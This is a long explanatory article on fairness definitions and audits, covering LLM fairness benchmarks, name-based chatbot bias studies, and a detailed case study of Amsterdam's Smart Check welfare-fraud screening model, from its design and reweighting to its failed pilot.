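| Groups to compare | Vary with the country and the request | Largely set by discrimination law |
| Population | Anyone who writes to it | The people who apply |
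| Outcome | Often none | Job performance, though only for people hired |
| Base rate | Undefined without an outcome | Can be estimated, with the same gap in the data |
| Control over the use | Mostly the user | The employer |

The employer can then choose a definition and audit the model on its own applicants, as with any other hiring tool. The definitions can conflict here too, because base rates may differ between groups of applicants. The employer still can't achieve unawareness, because the names, schools and clubs on a résumé can reveal gender or ethnicity. It also usually can't inspect the training data.

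### When treating groups alike is the mistake

In February 2024, Google's Gemini drew criticism for generating pictures of racially diverse Nazis. Wang, Phan and colleagues (2025) use this example in *Fairness through Difference Awareness* to argue that fairness sometimes requires a model to distinguish between groups. They reviewed 37 fairness benchmarks (standard sets of test questions) for language models and found that 32 were built on the idea that a fair model treats groups alike.

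They divide tests into three kinds:

- Descriptive tests ask about facts. One question asks which applicants a synagogue may favour when hiring an executive director. Under US law, it may restrict its search to Reform Jews.
- Normative tests ask for a value judgment, such as whether a Lakota or a white American should avoid wearing a war bonnet to a costume party.
- Correlation tests measure associations, such as the jobs a model supplies to complete "The woman worked as". They don't specify whether the answers should reflect the world as it is or as it should be.

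Developers can correct a factual error by giving the model a reliable source, but to correct a value judgment they first have to decide whose values to use.

Wang and colleagues built four descriptive and four normative benchmarks, each with 2,000 multiple-choice questions. In half of the questions the right answer distinguishes between two groups, and in the other half it treats them the same. They calculate two scores:

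- Difference awareness is the share of the first half in which the model picks the right group.
- Contextual awareness is the number of those correct picks, divided by that number plus the times the model picks a group in the second half.

A model that always picked a group, and picked the right group whenever there was one, would score 1 on difference awareness but 1,000 / 2,000 = 0.5 on contextual awareness. Random guessing scores about a third on both.

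The tests, run in late 2024, covered ten models from the Llama 3.1, Mistral, Gemma 2, GPT-4o and Claude 3.5 families. Two models, GPT-4o and the smaller Gemma 2, scored at least 0.95 out of 1 on two popular fairness benchmarks but rarely above 0.75 on the new benchmarks. More capable models had better contextual awareness but no better difference awareness.

The researchers then gave three of the larger models four instructions from earlier work on reducing bias, such as "Please ensure your answer is unbiased and does not rely on stereotypes". Difference awareness fell in nearly every case, most on the normative tests. Some models that had correctly identified women as overrepresented in an occupation now answered that neither sex was. Instructions to pay more attention to differences raised difference awareness but lowered contextual awareness.

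There is less evidence on training. Wang and colleagues compared five models before and after the general training that teaches a model to follow instructions, and both scores improved. They did not train a model specifically to be unbiased.

A low score on a normative test can also reflect a difference in values rather than a failure to recognise a disparity. One benchmark treats support for greater efforts to recruit Black management analysts as the correct answer, but a model that answers otherwise may have detected the disparity without endorsing that remedy. Wang and colleagues therefore suggest that users choose benchmarks whose values they accept, and generally advise against averaging scores across all eight.

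### Results for models from 2026

Tang, Truong and colleagues (2026) ran samples of these questions on 13 models, including OpenAI's GPT-5.5 and Anthropic's Claude Sonnet 4.6, for *In-Situ Behavioral Evaluation for LLM Fairness, Not Standardized-Test Scores*. They asked each question in 22 formats, for example with lettered or numbered options. These are the lowest and highest difference awareness scores across the formats:

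| Benchmark | GPT-5.5 | Claude Sonnet 4.6 |
|---|---|---|
| Religions by country | 0.20–0.30 | 0.24–0.29 |
| Groups overrepresented in occupations | 0.85–0.90 | 0.62–0.87 |
| US law | 0.75–0.79 | 0.81–0.86 |
| Asylum claims | 0.46–0.68 | 0.60–0.74 |
| More harmful assumptions | 0.14–0.40 | 0.51–0.64 |
| More harmful phrases | 0.26–0.55 | 0.34–0.58 |
| Affirmative action | 0.70–0.88 | 0.76–0.97 |
| Cultural appropriation | 0.47–0.61 | 0.68–0.85 |

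The problem therefore persists in models released after 2024. On harmful assumptions, GPT-5.5 had a contextual awareness of at least 0.96, so it rarely distinguished between groups when it shouldn't, but it missed most of the cases where it should. The religion scores look less trustworthy. Phi-4 Mini, a far smaller model, scored 0.43 to 0.50 on religion, which suggests the benchmark measures something besides knowledge.

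Some questions on BBQ, an older benchmark, don't contain enough information to answer. A score of 0 means the model leans towards neither stereotypes nor their opposites. GPT-5.5 and Claude Sonnet 4.6 both scored within 0.01 of 0 on race and gender. On age, GPT-5.5 scored 0.07 to 0.12 and Claude Sonnet 4.6 scored 0.19 to 0.39.

Tang and colleagues conclude that such tests are unreliable, because the format typically explained 90 percent of the variance in difference awareness scores. But they compared the effect of format only with random variation between repeated runs, so the percentage can be high even when scores barely change, as with GPT-5.5 on US law. The range in the table is more informative, and a range of 0.14 to 0.40 is too wide for anyone to rely on a single format.

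They propose observing conversations instead. In their experiment, two copies of a model discussed a question, and one was assigned an identity. Across 8 million conversations using eight openly available models, some copies told they were Black, older or female gave in less often than copies told they were white, young or male. The pattern was clearest in the Ministral 3 and Qwen3 models. The experiment did not include GPT-5.5 or Claude Sonnet 4.6.

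### Whether answers change with the user's name

Benchmarks mostly test how a model treats the people it is asked about. A chatbot might also treat its own users differently from one another. OpenAI researchers Eloundou, Beutel and colleagues (2024) tested this in *First-Person Fairness in Chatbots*, using ChatGPT's ability to remember a user's name. They took 1.1 million opening messages from real chats and generated new answers as if the user had a different name, one that suggested a gender and sometimes a race.

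GPT-4o then compared pairs of answers, with no indication of which name had produced which. It judged whether giving one answer to a woman and the other to a man would be a harmful stereotype. Since answers vary by chance, the researchers subtracted the rate of reversed stereotypes from the rate of stereotypes. For example, a request for "ECE" projects could refer to education or engineering. Suppose women get education projects 60 percent of the time and men get them 40 percent of the time. A random pair fits the stereotype (education for the woman, engineering for the man) in 0.6 × 0.6 = 36 percent of cases and reverses it in 0.4 × 0.4 = 16 percent, for a net rate of 20 percent.

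The actual net rate was much lower, below 0.1 percent for all six models in a random sample of chats. Rates were highest for open-ended tasks. GPT-3.5 Turbo exceeded 2 percent when writing stories, while the other models stayed below 1 percent on every task. The quality of answers did not differ significantly by gender or race. On 19 tasks chosen partly because they showed bias, rates were roughly 3 to 12 times lower than before reinforcement learning, a late stage of training that rewards preferred answers.

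These figures describe models from 2024 and come from the company that made them. GPT-4o's ratings agreed closely with people's on gender (a correlation of 0.86) but much less on stereotypes about Hispanic users (0.34). The study covered only English messages and mostly American names. It also kept each message the same, so it couldn't detect whether ChatGPT responds differently depending on how people write.

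Later work has looked at other cues. *Beyond Third-Person Audits* (Abeliuk, Alarcón and colleagues, 2026) tested Chilean names on three models and found the most consistent differences in answers about employment. The paper distinguishes names from writing style and from identities that users state outright, and warns that a chatbot's memory can carry any of these into later chats. *The Personalization Trap* (2025) reports that stored user profiles significantly changed the emotional reasoning scores of 11 of 15 models, mostly for the worse. *When Chatbots Accommodate* (2026) found that GPT-4.1's rate of agreement with statements of belief was 19 percentage points higher for women than for men, though the analysis was exploratory and some groups were small.

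A model that passes a fairness test using names to signal a user's group may fail one that uses a different cue. *Different Demographic Cues Yield Inconsistent Conclusions About LLM Personalization and Bias* (2026) addresses this problem. According to Abeliuk and colleagues' summary of related research, even the subject of a conversation can act as a cue to a user's group. Auditors should therefore report which cues a test varied.

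### Fairness for each use or for the whole model

Anthis and colleagues propose evaluating fairness in specific contexts, with measures tied to real uses and harms. An employer would choose one definition for ranking applicants, and a hospital would choose another for prioritising patients. This approach works when an organisation controls how the model is used. Ordinary chat involves only the developer and the user, so there is no such organisation to choose a definition. OpenAI's researchers divided chats into 66 tasks, but only 30 percent of the messages they classified fitted any of them. A developer that set a definition for each task would still need a default for the remaining messages.

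Developers also set defaults for organisations that do control how a model is used. In September 2026, TypeSafe AI released Jev, a model that picks options or gives scores for other software to act on directly. The company does not adapt Jev to customers' data, and "the same weights serve every account". *When the Top Answer Decides* (2026) found no bias measurements in the documentation it checked for Jev and similar models. If such a model favours men in close cases, every customer that does not test for this bias inherits it.

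The two positions are compatible, and Anthis and colleagues themselves want developers to share data on how their models are used and to support outside evaluation. Developers could publish results by task, including the cues and formats they tested, and warn customers before changing a model. Customers would still have to choose a fairness definition and test the model on the people it affects.

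A developer can't avoid choosing a fairness definition by telling its model to be unbiased, because such instructions made models overlook real differences between groups. An employer that wants applicants treated alike can add such an instruction itself, but a museum that wants historically accurate pictures may be unable to remove one the developer built in.

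## Amsterdam's welfare screening model

Amsterdam designed Smart Check, a model for screening welfare applications, between 2019 and 2023. Because the city built its own model for a single decision, it had control that users of a general-purpose model lack. It chose the target, the fairness definition and the cut-off. It also consulted the people affected, tested for bias before launch, and stopped when the live results were poor.

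Lighthouse Reports' *Amsterdam spent years trying to build an unbiased welfare fraud algorithm* gives the fullest account of the model's figures. Pulitzer Center's *Inside Amsterdam's High-Stakes Experiment To Create Fair Welfare AI* (2025) is a joint investigation by Lighthouse Reports, MIT Technology Review and the Dutch newspaper Trouw that tells the story of the project. The city gave the journalists its code and several versions of the model. Lighthouse Reports' *The Limits of Ethical AI* explains that data protection law barred the city from sharing applicants' records, so city staff ran the journalists' tests on the real data and returned only totals.

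### What the model was for

A caseworker reads every welfare application in Amsterdam and can refer suspicious ones to investigators. The investigators may request bank statements, summon the applicant or visit the applicant's home. The applicant may have to wait for money during the investigation. More than half of these investigations find no wrongdoing.

Smart Check was meant to replace the caseworker's first screening and refer fewer people, a larger share of whom had made real errors. According to Trouw's *Amsterdam Wanted To Use AI To Make Social Assistance Fairer* (2025), the aim was to keep people out of debt rather than to catch as many fraudsters as possible, since anyone who is overpaid has to repay the excess. The city projected that the model would spare up to 125 people from debt collection and save €2.4 million a year.

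Officials knew the risks of algorithmic screening. A national algorithm for childcare benefits had contributed to a scandal in which the state wrongly accused nearly 35,000 parents of fraud, and the Dutch government resigned over it in 2021. Amsterdam had also once used a crude scorecard that counted education, neighbourhood, parenthood and gender as risk factors.

The new model was an explainable boosting machine, which lets staff see how much each characteristic adds to a person's score. It used 15 characteristics, including previous benefits, total assets and the number of registered addresses. The designers left out gender, nationality and age, and tried to avoid stand-ins for them such as postcodes. A score above 0.56 sent the application to an enforcement officer, who checked whether it needed investigating. A second officer then investigated, and a third employee made the decision.

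The city trained the model on about 3,400 past investigations. It admitted that the labels reflected staff's subjective interpretations of "worth investigating", so the model could learn staff prejudices as if they were facts about applicants.

The other problem was that the training records covered only people already selected for investigation. More than 50 percent of the training cases were labelled worth investigating, whereas caseworkers flagged only about 7 percent of people. Suppose that half the training cases and 5 percent of live applications are worth investigating, and that the two groups differ in no other way. A score of 0.56 then corresponds to a real chance of about 6 percent that a live application is worth investigating. To flag only people with a real chance above 56 percent, the city would have needed a cut-off of about 0.96.

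### The Participation Council says no

In autumn 2021, city staff first presented the plan to the Participation Council, a 15-member advisory body that includes benefit recipients and advocates. Its feedback led the city to use fewer characteristics and to drop age. But the Council stopped taking part after two more meetings, and in March 2022 it wrote that the experiment affected citizens' fundamental rights and should end. It argued that only about 3 percent of applications were fraudulent, so using an algorithm on all of them was disproportionate.

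The figure supports the Council's worry about needless investigations, but that worry applies to screening by caseworkers too. Out of 1,000 applications, about 30 would be fraudulent. If caseworkers sent 70 to investigators and more than half of the investigations found nothing, more than 35 people were investigated needlessly. A better screening method could have reduced that number. Smart Check looked for serious mistakes as well as fraud, so more than 3 percent of applications may have needed attention.

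The city's data protection officer, its Personal Data Commission and the consulting firm Deloitte all approved the project, and the city went ahead. Paul de Koning, who managed the pilot, doubted that the whole Council would ever have supported it, because there was "too much emotion in that group". But the Council's letter gave a reason that the city could have answered by publishing figures, such as how many needless investigations it would accept for each serious error found.

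Elected politicians had even less influence. City council members heard about Smart Check only in March 2023, the month officials planned to start the pilot. One of them, Elisabeth IJmker of the Green Party, said the council was "being informed" rather than asked to vote.

### The first model under four definitions

The city's analytics team tested the first version in May 2022. Lighthouse Reports calculated four measures for applicants with and without Dutch nationality:

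| | Non-Dutch | Dutch | Worse off |
|---|---|---|---|
| Flagged (selection rate) | 53.04% | 34.58% | Non-Dutch |
| Wrongly flagged, among people flagged (false discovery rate) | 33.33% | 39.60% | Dutch |
| Wrongly flagged, among the whole group (false positive share) | 17.68% | 13.70% | Non-Dutch |
| Wrongly flagged, among people not worth investigating (false positive rate) | 43.88% | 25.86% | Non-Dutch |

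The last two rows also give the recorded base rates, because the false positive share equals the false positive rate multiplied by the share of people not worth investigating. For non-Dutch applicants, the share not worth investigating is 17.68 / 43.88, or 40 percent, so their base rate is about 60 percent. For Dutch applicants, the base rate is about 47 percent. The definitions were bound to conflict because the base rates differ so much and the model is so inaccurate.

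Both the size and the direction of the disparity depend on the measure. Non-Dutch applicants were 1.3 times as likely as Dutch applicants to be wrongly flagged if we count everyone in each group, and 1.7 times as likely if we count only people who had done nothing to warrant an investigation. Among flagged applicants, however, a larger share of the Dutch had been flagged by mistake.

### Why the city chose the false positive share

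The city's data teams had their own guide, *The Fairness Handbook* (City of Amsterdam, 2022), which uses the Fairness Tree from the Aequitas toolkit. For decisions that can hurt people, the tree offers three options: equal false discovery rates, equal false positive rates, or equal false positives as a share of each group. The third is for an organisation concerned with everyone in the group, regardless of what they did.

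The city chose the false positive share for Smart Check. Officials wanted to spread the burden of needless investigations evenly across groups, and thought the false discovery rate put too much weight on the model's efficiency. The false positive share is also practical because, as the handbook points out, it requires only the number of wrong flags and the size of the group. A false positive rate requires an estimate of how many unflagged people had nothing wrong with their applications, and officials seldom investigate those people.

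Other Amsterdam data scientists had used the same tree for a model that helped prioritise reports of illegal holiday rentals. In a blog post for the City of Amsterdam, they wrote that an investigation is a burden and should happen only when necessary. This reasoning resembles that behind Smart Check's measure, but it led them to choose equal false positive rates. They treated a ratio between 0.8 and 1.25 as acceptable. The first version of Smart Check would have failed that standard on either measure, though only narrowly on the false positive share.

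An innocent non-Dutch applicant has good reason to prefer the rental team's choice. If the city had reduced the non-Dutch false positive share to the Dutch figure of 13.70 percent, 34 percent of innocent non-Dutch applicants would still have been flagged, compared with 26 percent of innocent Dutch applicants. This is because a smaller share of non-Dutch applicants in these records were innocent. Equalizing the false positive share allows more errors per innocent person in whichever group has the higher recorded base rate, and caseworkers' prejudice may have raised that rate.

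This objection matters less in live use, where most people in every group have done nothing wrong. If 6 percent of one group and 4 percent of another are worth investigating, an equal false positive share of 5 percent means false positive rates of 5.3 and 5.2 percent. The city's choice was therefore more reasonable for new applications than it appears from the first test's figures.

A more serious problem comes at an earlier step in the tree, where the organisation has to say whether it trusts the labels. The rental team said it generally did. For Smart Check, the city knew the labels were subjective, and answering "no" leads to counterfactual fairness instead of any comparison of errors. None of the three error measures can correct for investigators who judge one group more harshly.

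The chosen definition also did not count applicants whom the model should have flagged but missed. By the same figures, about 56 percent of Dutch applicants who were worth investigating went unflagged, compared with 41 percent of non-Dutch ones. If the purpose was to stop people from receiving money they would later have to repay, those misses were also harmful, and they affected Dutch applicants more often.

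### Reweighting the training data

Before the live pilot, the city ran the model on applications from April 2021 to March 2022. Experts re-examined the ones it flagged, with no consequences for the applicants. People with a non-Western nationality were almost twice as likely to be wrongly flagged as those with a Western one, and men were 14 percent more likely than women.

The team knew that the project would end if it couldn't correct the bias, so it reweighted the training data. A weight determines how much a case counts when the model learns. The usual method divides the number of cases there would be if the label were unrelated to the group by the actual number. Suppose the data contain 100 people of each kind of nationality:

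| | Cases | Expected if unrelated | Weight | Weighted cases |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Western, worth investigating | 40 | 50 | 1.25 | 50 |
| Western, not worth investigating | 60 | 50 | 0.83 | 50 |
| Non-Western, worth investigating | 60 | 50 | 0.83 | 50 |
| Non-Western, not worth investigating | 40 | 50 | 1.25 | 50 |

The city's weights went in these directions. After reweighting, both groups in the example have a base rate of 50 percent, so the model gains less from using characteristics that only indicate nationality. Reweighting removes the recorded difference between the groups. This corrects the data if caseworkers' prejudice produced the difference, but if the difference is partly real, the model will underestimate risk in one group and overestimate it in the other.

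Reweighting achieved its main goal. Western and non-Western applicants now had almost the same false positive share, and so did Dutch and non-Dutch applicants. Internal tests also suggested that the model was 20 percent more accurate than caseworkers. The city did not try to correct the gap between men and women, which remained.

Full-time parents had already been more likely than other applicants to be wrongly flagged, and Lighthouse Reports found that reweighting widened the gap. The city had not noticed because its bias analysis did not consider whether applicants had children. Hans de Zwart, a digital rights advocate who informally advised the city, had warned officials of a related problem, that a model could look fair to migrants overall but still be unfair to migrant women, or to migrant women in certain postcodes.

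### Whether narrowing one gap must widen another

Reweighting also widened the gap in false discovery rates. According to Lighthouse Reports, when base rates differ, reducing the gap in false positive rates is mathematically guaranteed to widen the gap in false discovery rates, selection rates or both.

The mathematics doesn't support that claim. The impossibility results show that the gaps can't all be zero, except in special cases. They don't prevent several gaps from shrinking together. Here are two changes to the first model that narrow the gap in false positive rates without widening either of the others:

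| Gap between non-Dutch and Dutch applicants | First model | Half as many errors of each kind in both groups | One in five non-Dutch flags withdrawn at random |
|---|---|---|---|
| Selection rate | 18.5 points | 15.6 points | 7.9 points |
| False discovery rate | 6.3 points | 1.1 points | 6.3 points |
| False positive share | 4.0 points | 2.0 points | 0.4 points |
| False positive rate | 18.0 points | 9.0 points | 9.2 points |

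The first change needs better data or a better model. The second needs neither, but it would be a bad policy because it would ignore what the city knows about each applicant and miss more people who need attention.

The claim is closer to the truth if the city can only move the cut-offs. Non-Dutch applicants had the higher false positive rate and the lower false discovery rate. Raising their cut-off would reduce their false positive rate, but it would usually reduce their false discovery rate too, which widens the gap in that measure. The trade-off is therefore likely if the model itself doesn't improve, but a team that believes it is unavoidable may stop looking for better data too soon.

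No theorem requires a model that becomes fairer by nationality to become less fair to parents, though Lighthouse Reports also describes trade-offs between groups as unavoidable. The city could have included parenthood in the reweighting and checked whether both gaps narrowed, but each added characteristic leaves fewer cases in each combination of characteristics.

### The live pilot

The model then screened nearly 1,600 real applications in a pilot. Lighthouse Reports says the pilot ran from June to August 2023, but the City of Amsterdam's *Researchworthiness*, the model's entry in the government's Algorithm Register, lists April to July.

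The bias reversed, with women now 22 percent more likely than men to be wrongly flagged, and Dutch applicants more likely than non-Dutch ones. The model also failed at its main task. It increased the number of investigations, and the applications it flagged were hardly more likely to need one than those flagged by caseworkers.

Sources disagree about how the city made that comparison. According to the Pulitzer Center, a human and the model reviewed the same applications. Lighthouse Reports writes that the model fully replaced the caseworkers' screening, so the city could no longer compare its biases with theirs. If Lighthouse Reports is right, the comparison relies on caseworkers' results from an earlier period, when the applicants may have been different.

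The register entry, which the city last changed in September 2025, is marked "out of use" but still contains the claims the city made before the pilot. It describes the model as better than staff at finding applications worth investigating and more even-handed on almost all sensitive characteristics. It does not mention that the pilot contradicted these claims.

### What might explain the reversal

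The low cut-off probably explains the extra investigations. Lighthouse Reports concludes the same, because false positives rose relative to false negatives, and considers the problem easy to fix. It finds the reversal harder to explain.

Reweighting may have overcorrected. If non-Dutch applicants in the training data made more errors, removing that difference would have led the model to flag too many Dutch applicants. But the same reweighting had produced nearly equal results before the pilot, and because the city reweighted only by nationality, overcorrection doesn't easily explain why the gap between men and women also reversed.

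Chance is another possible explanation, but we cannot judge it from a relative figure such as "22 percent more likely" without the underlying rates. Suppose the pilot included 800 men and 800 women. If 10 percent of the men and 12.2 percent of the women were wrongly flagged, the gap would be 2.2 points with a margin of error of 3.1, too small to distinguish from chance. If the rates were 20 and 24.4 percent, the gap of 4.4 points would just exceed its margin of 4.1.

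The people who applied in summer 2023 may also have differed from those of two years earlier, in ways that affected women and Dutch applicants most.

The staff who judged the flags could also have caused the change. A flag counts as wrong when an employee decides that the application didn't need investigating. If staff in the pilot cleared women more readily than men, more of the flags against women would count as errors, and the model would look biased against women even if it treated both sexes alike. The same doubt applies to the caseworkers' figures, which also showed more wrong flags for women and Dutch applicants.

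The totals the city released aren't enough to distinguish between these explanations. When staff reran parts of the analysis, they could not recreate the original split between training and test data, and their results for the reweighted model differed somewhat from those in the city's bias report. A better test would be to have the same staff judge a random sample of flagged and unflagged applications from both periods, without knowing the applicant's group or whether the model had flagged the application.

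### The shutdown

Members of the team wanted about 12 more months to refine the model. De Koning conceded that the city could not "definitely" say that the model didn't discriminate. No amount of testing could have established that, because some gap or uncertainty always remains. The team could have tested the model against a tolerance if one had been agreed before the pilot.

In late November 2023 Rutger Groot Wassink, the official in charge of social affairs, told the city council that he was stopping the pilot. He later said he would have found it very hard to justify a pilot that revealed enormous bias. *The Limits of Ethical AI*, however, dates the end of the whole project to autumn 2024. The city put the cost at roughly €500,000, plus €35,000 for Deloitte, but said this was an estimate because existing staff had done much of the work.

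When the city stopped the model, screening returned to caseworkers, whose decisions the city had found to be biased against women and Dutch applicants. Loek Berkers, a data scientist who had worked on Smart Check, objected that returning to caseworkers was not treated as a decision. Jiahao Chen, an ethical-AI consultant, asked why people hold AI to a higher standard than human staff, when nobody had tried to correct the caseworkers' bias systematically.

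They have a point about the double standard, but it doesn't show that the city should have kept the model. In the pilot, Smart Check was wrong more often about the same groups as the caseworkers had been. It also sent more people to investigators, and each investigation was hardly more likely to find a problem, so going back to caseworkers probably meant fewer needless investigations.

The city still needs to examine the caseworkers. It promised a report on human bias in the welfare process but postponed it several times. Complaints are unlikely to reveal such bias, because applicants can't see how officials treated everyone else. In *Afdoening motie 780 van het lid Veldhuyzen van de Lijst Ahmadi-Veldhuyzen*, a 2024 letter to the city council, the city counted 301 complaints in three years about how its work and income department treated people. Since 2020, only four had been registered with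 the word "discrimination" in the subject description. In the same letter, the city announced a pilot that would add random checks to those prompted by suspicion, to see whether bias plays a role. Random checks are a better way to detect bias than complaints, provided the city records the results by group.

### What the participants concluded

Harry Bodaar, a welfare policy adviser to the city, said Amsterdam would no longer use AI to evaluate applicants. He thought it might have been a mistake to begin with one of the most complicated systems. De Koning's team had hoped to find out whether a simpler model, a higher cut-off or more testing could have worked, but the city's decision leaves that question open.

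De Zwart thought no further testing could have rescued the project. He said the city had used every tool recommended for responsible AI and had continued with "something that is fundamentally a bad idea". He doubts that a government may legitimately use data on past behaviour to judge what citizens will do. The pilot can't settle whether he is right, because a model could fail for ordinary technical reasons such as a bad cut-off, and his objection would apply even to an accurate model.

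IJmker pointed out that political questions, such as which kinds of profiling are justified, had never come before the city council as policy, and she feared that the many protocols had obscured them. She and her colleagues also asked what else the city could have spent the money on, such as staff to contact residents in person. Anke van der Vliet of the Participation Council would have preferred the city to work on benefits that lag behind the cost of living, the paperwork people must file to keep them, and officials' distrust of recipients.

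De Zwart suggested using an algorithm instead to find people who are entitled to welfare but don't apply. A false positive would then lead to an unnecessary letter rather than an investigation, and the most harmful error would be missing someone who needs the money. The city would still have to compare groups, but under the Fairness Tree it would focus on the people the model missed.
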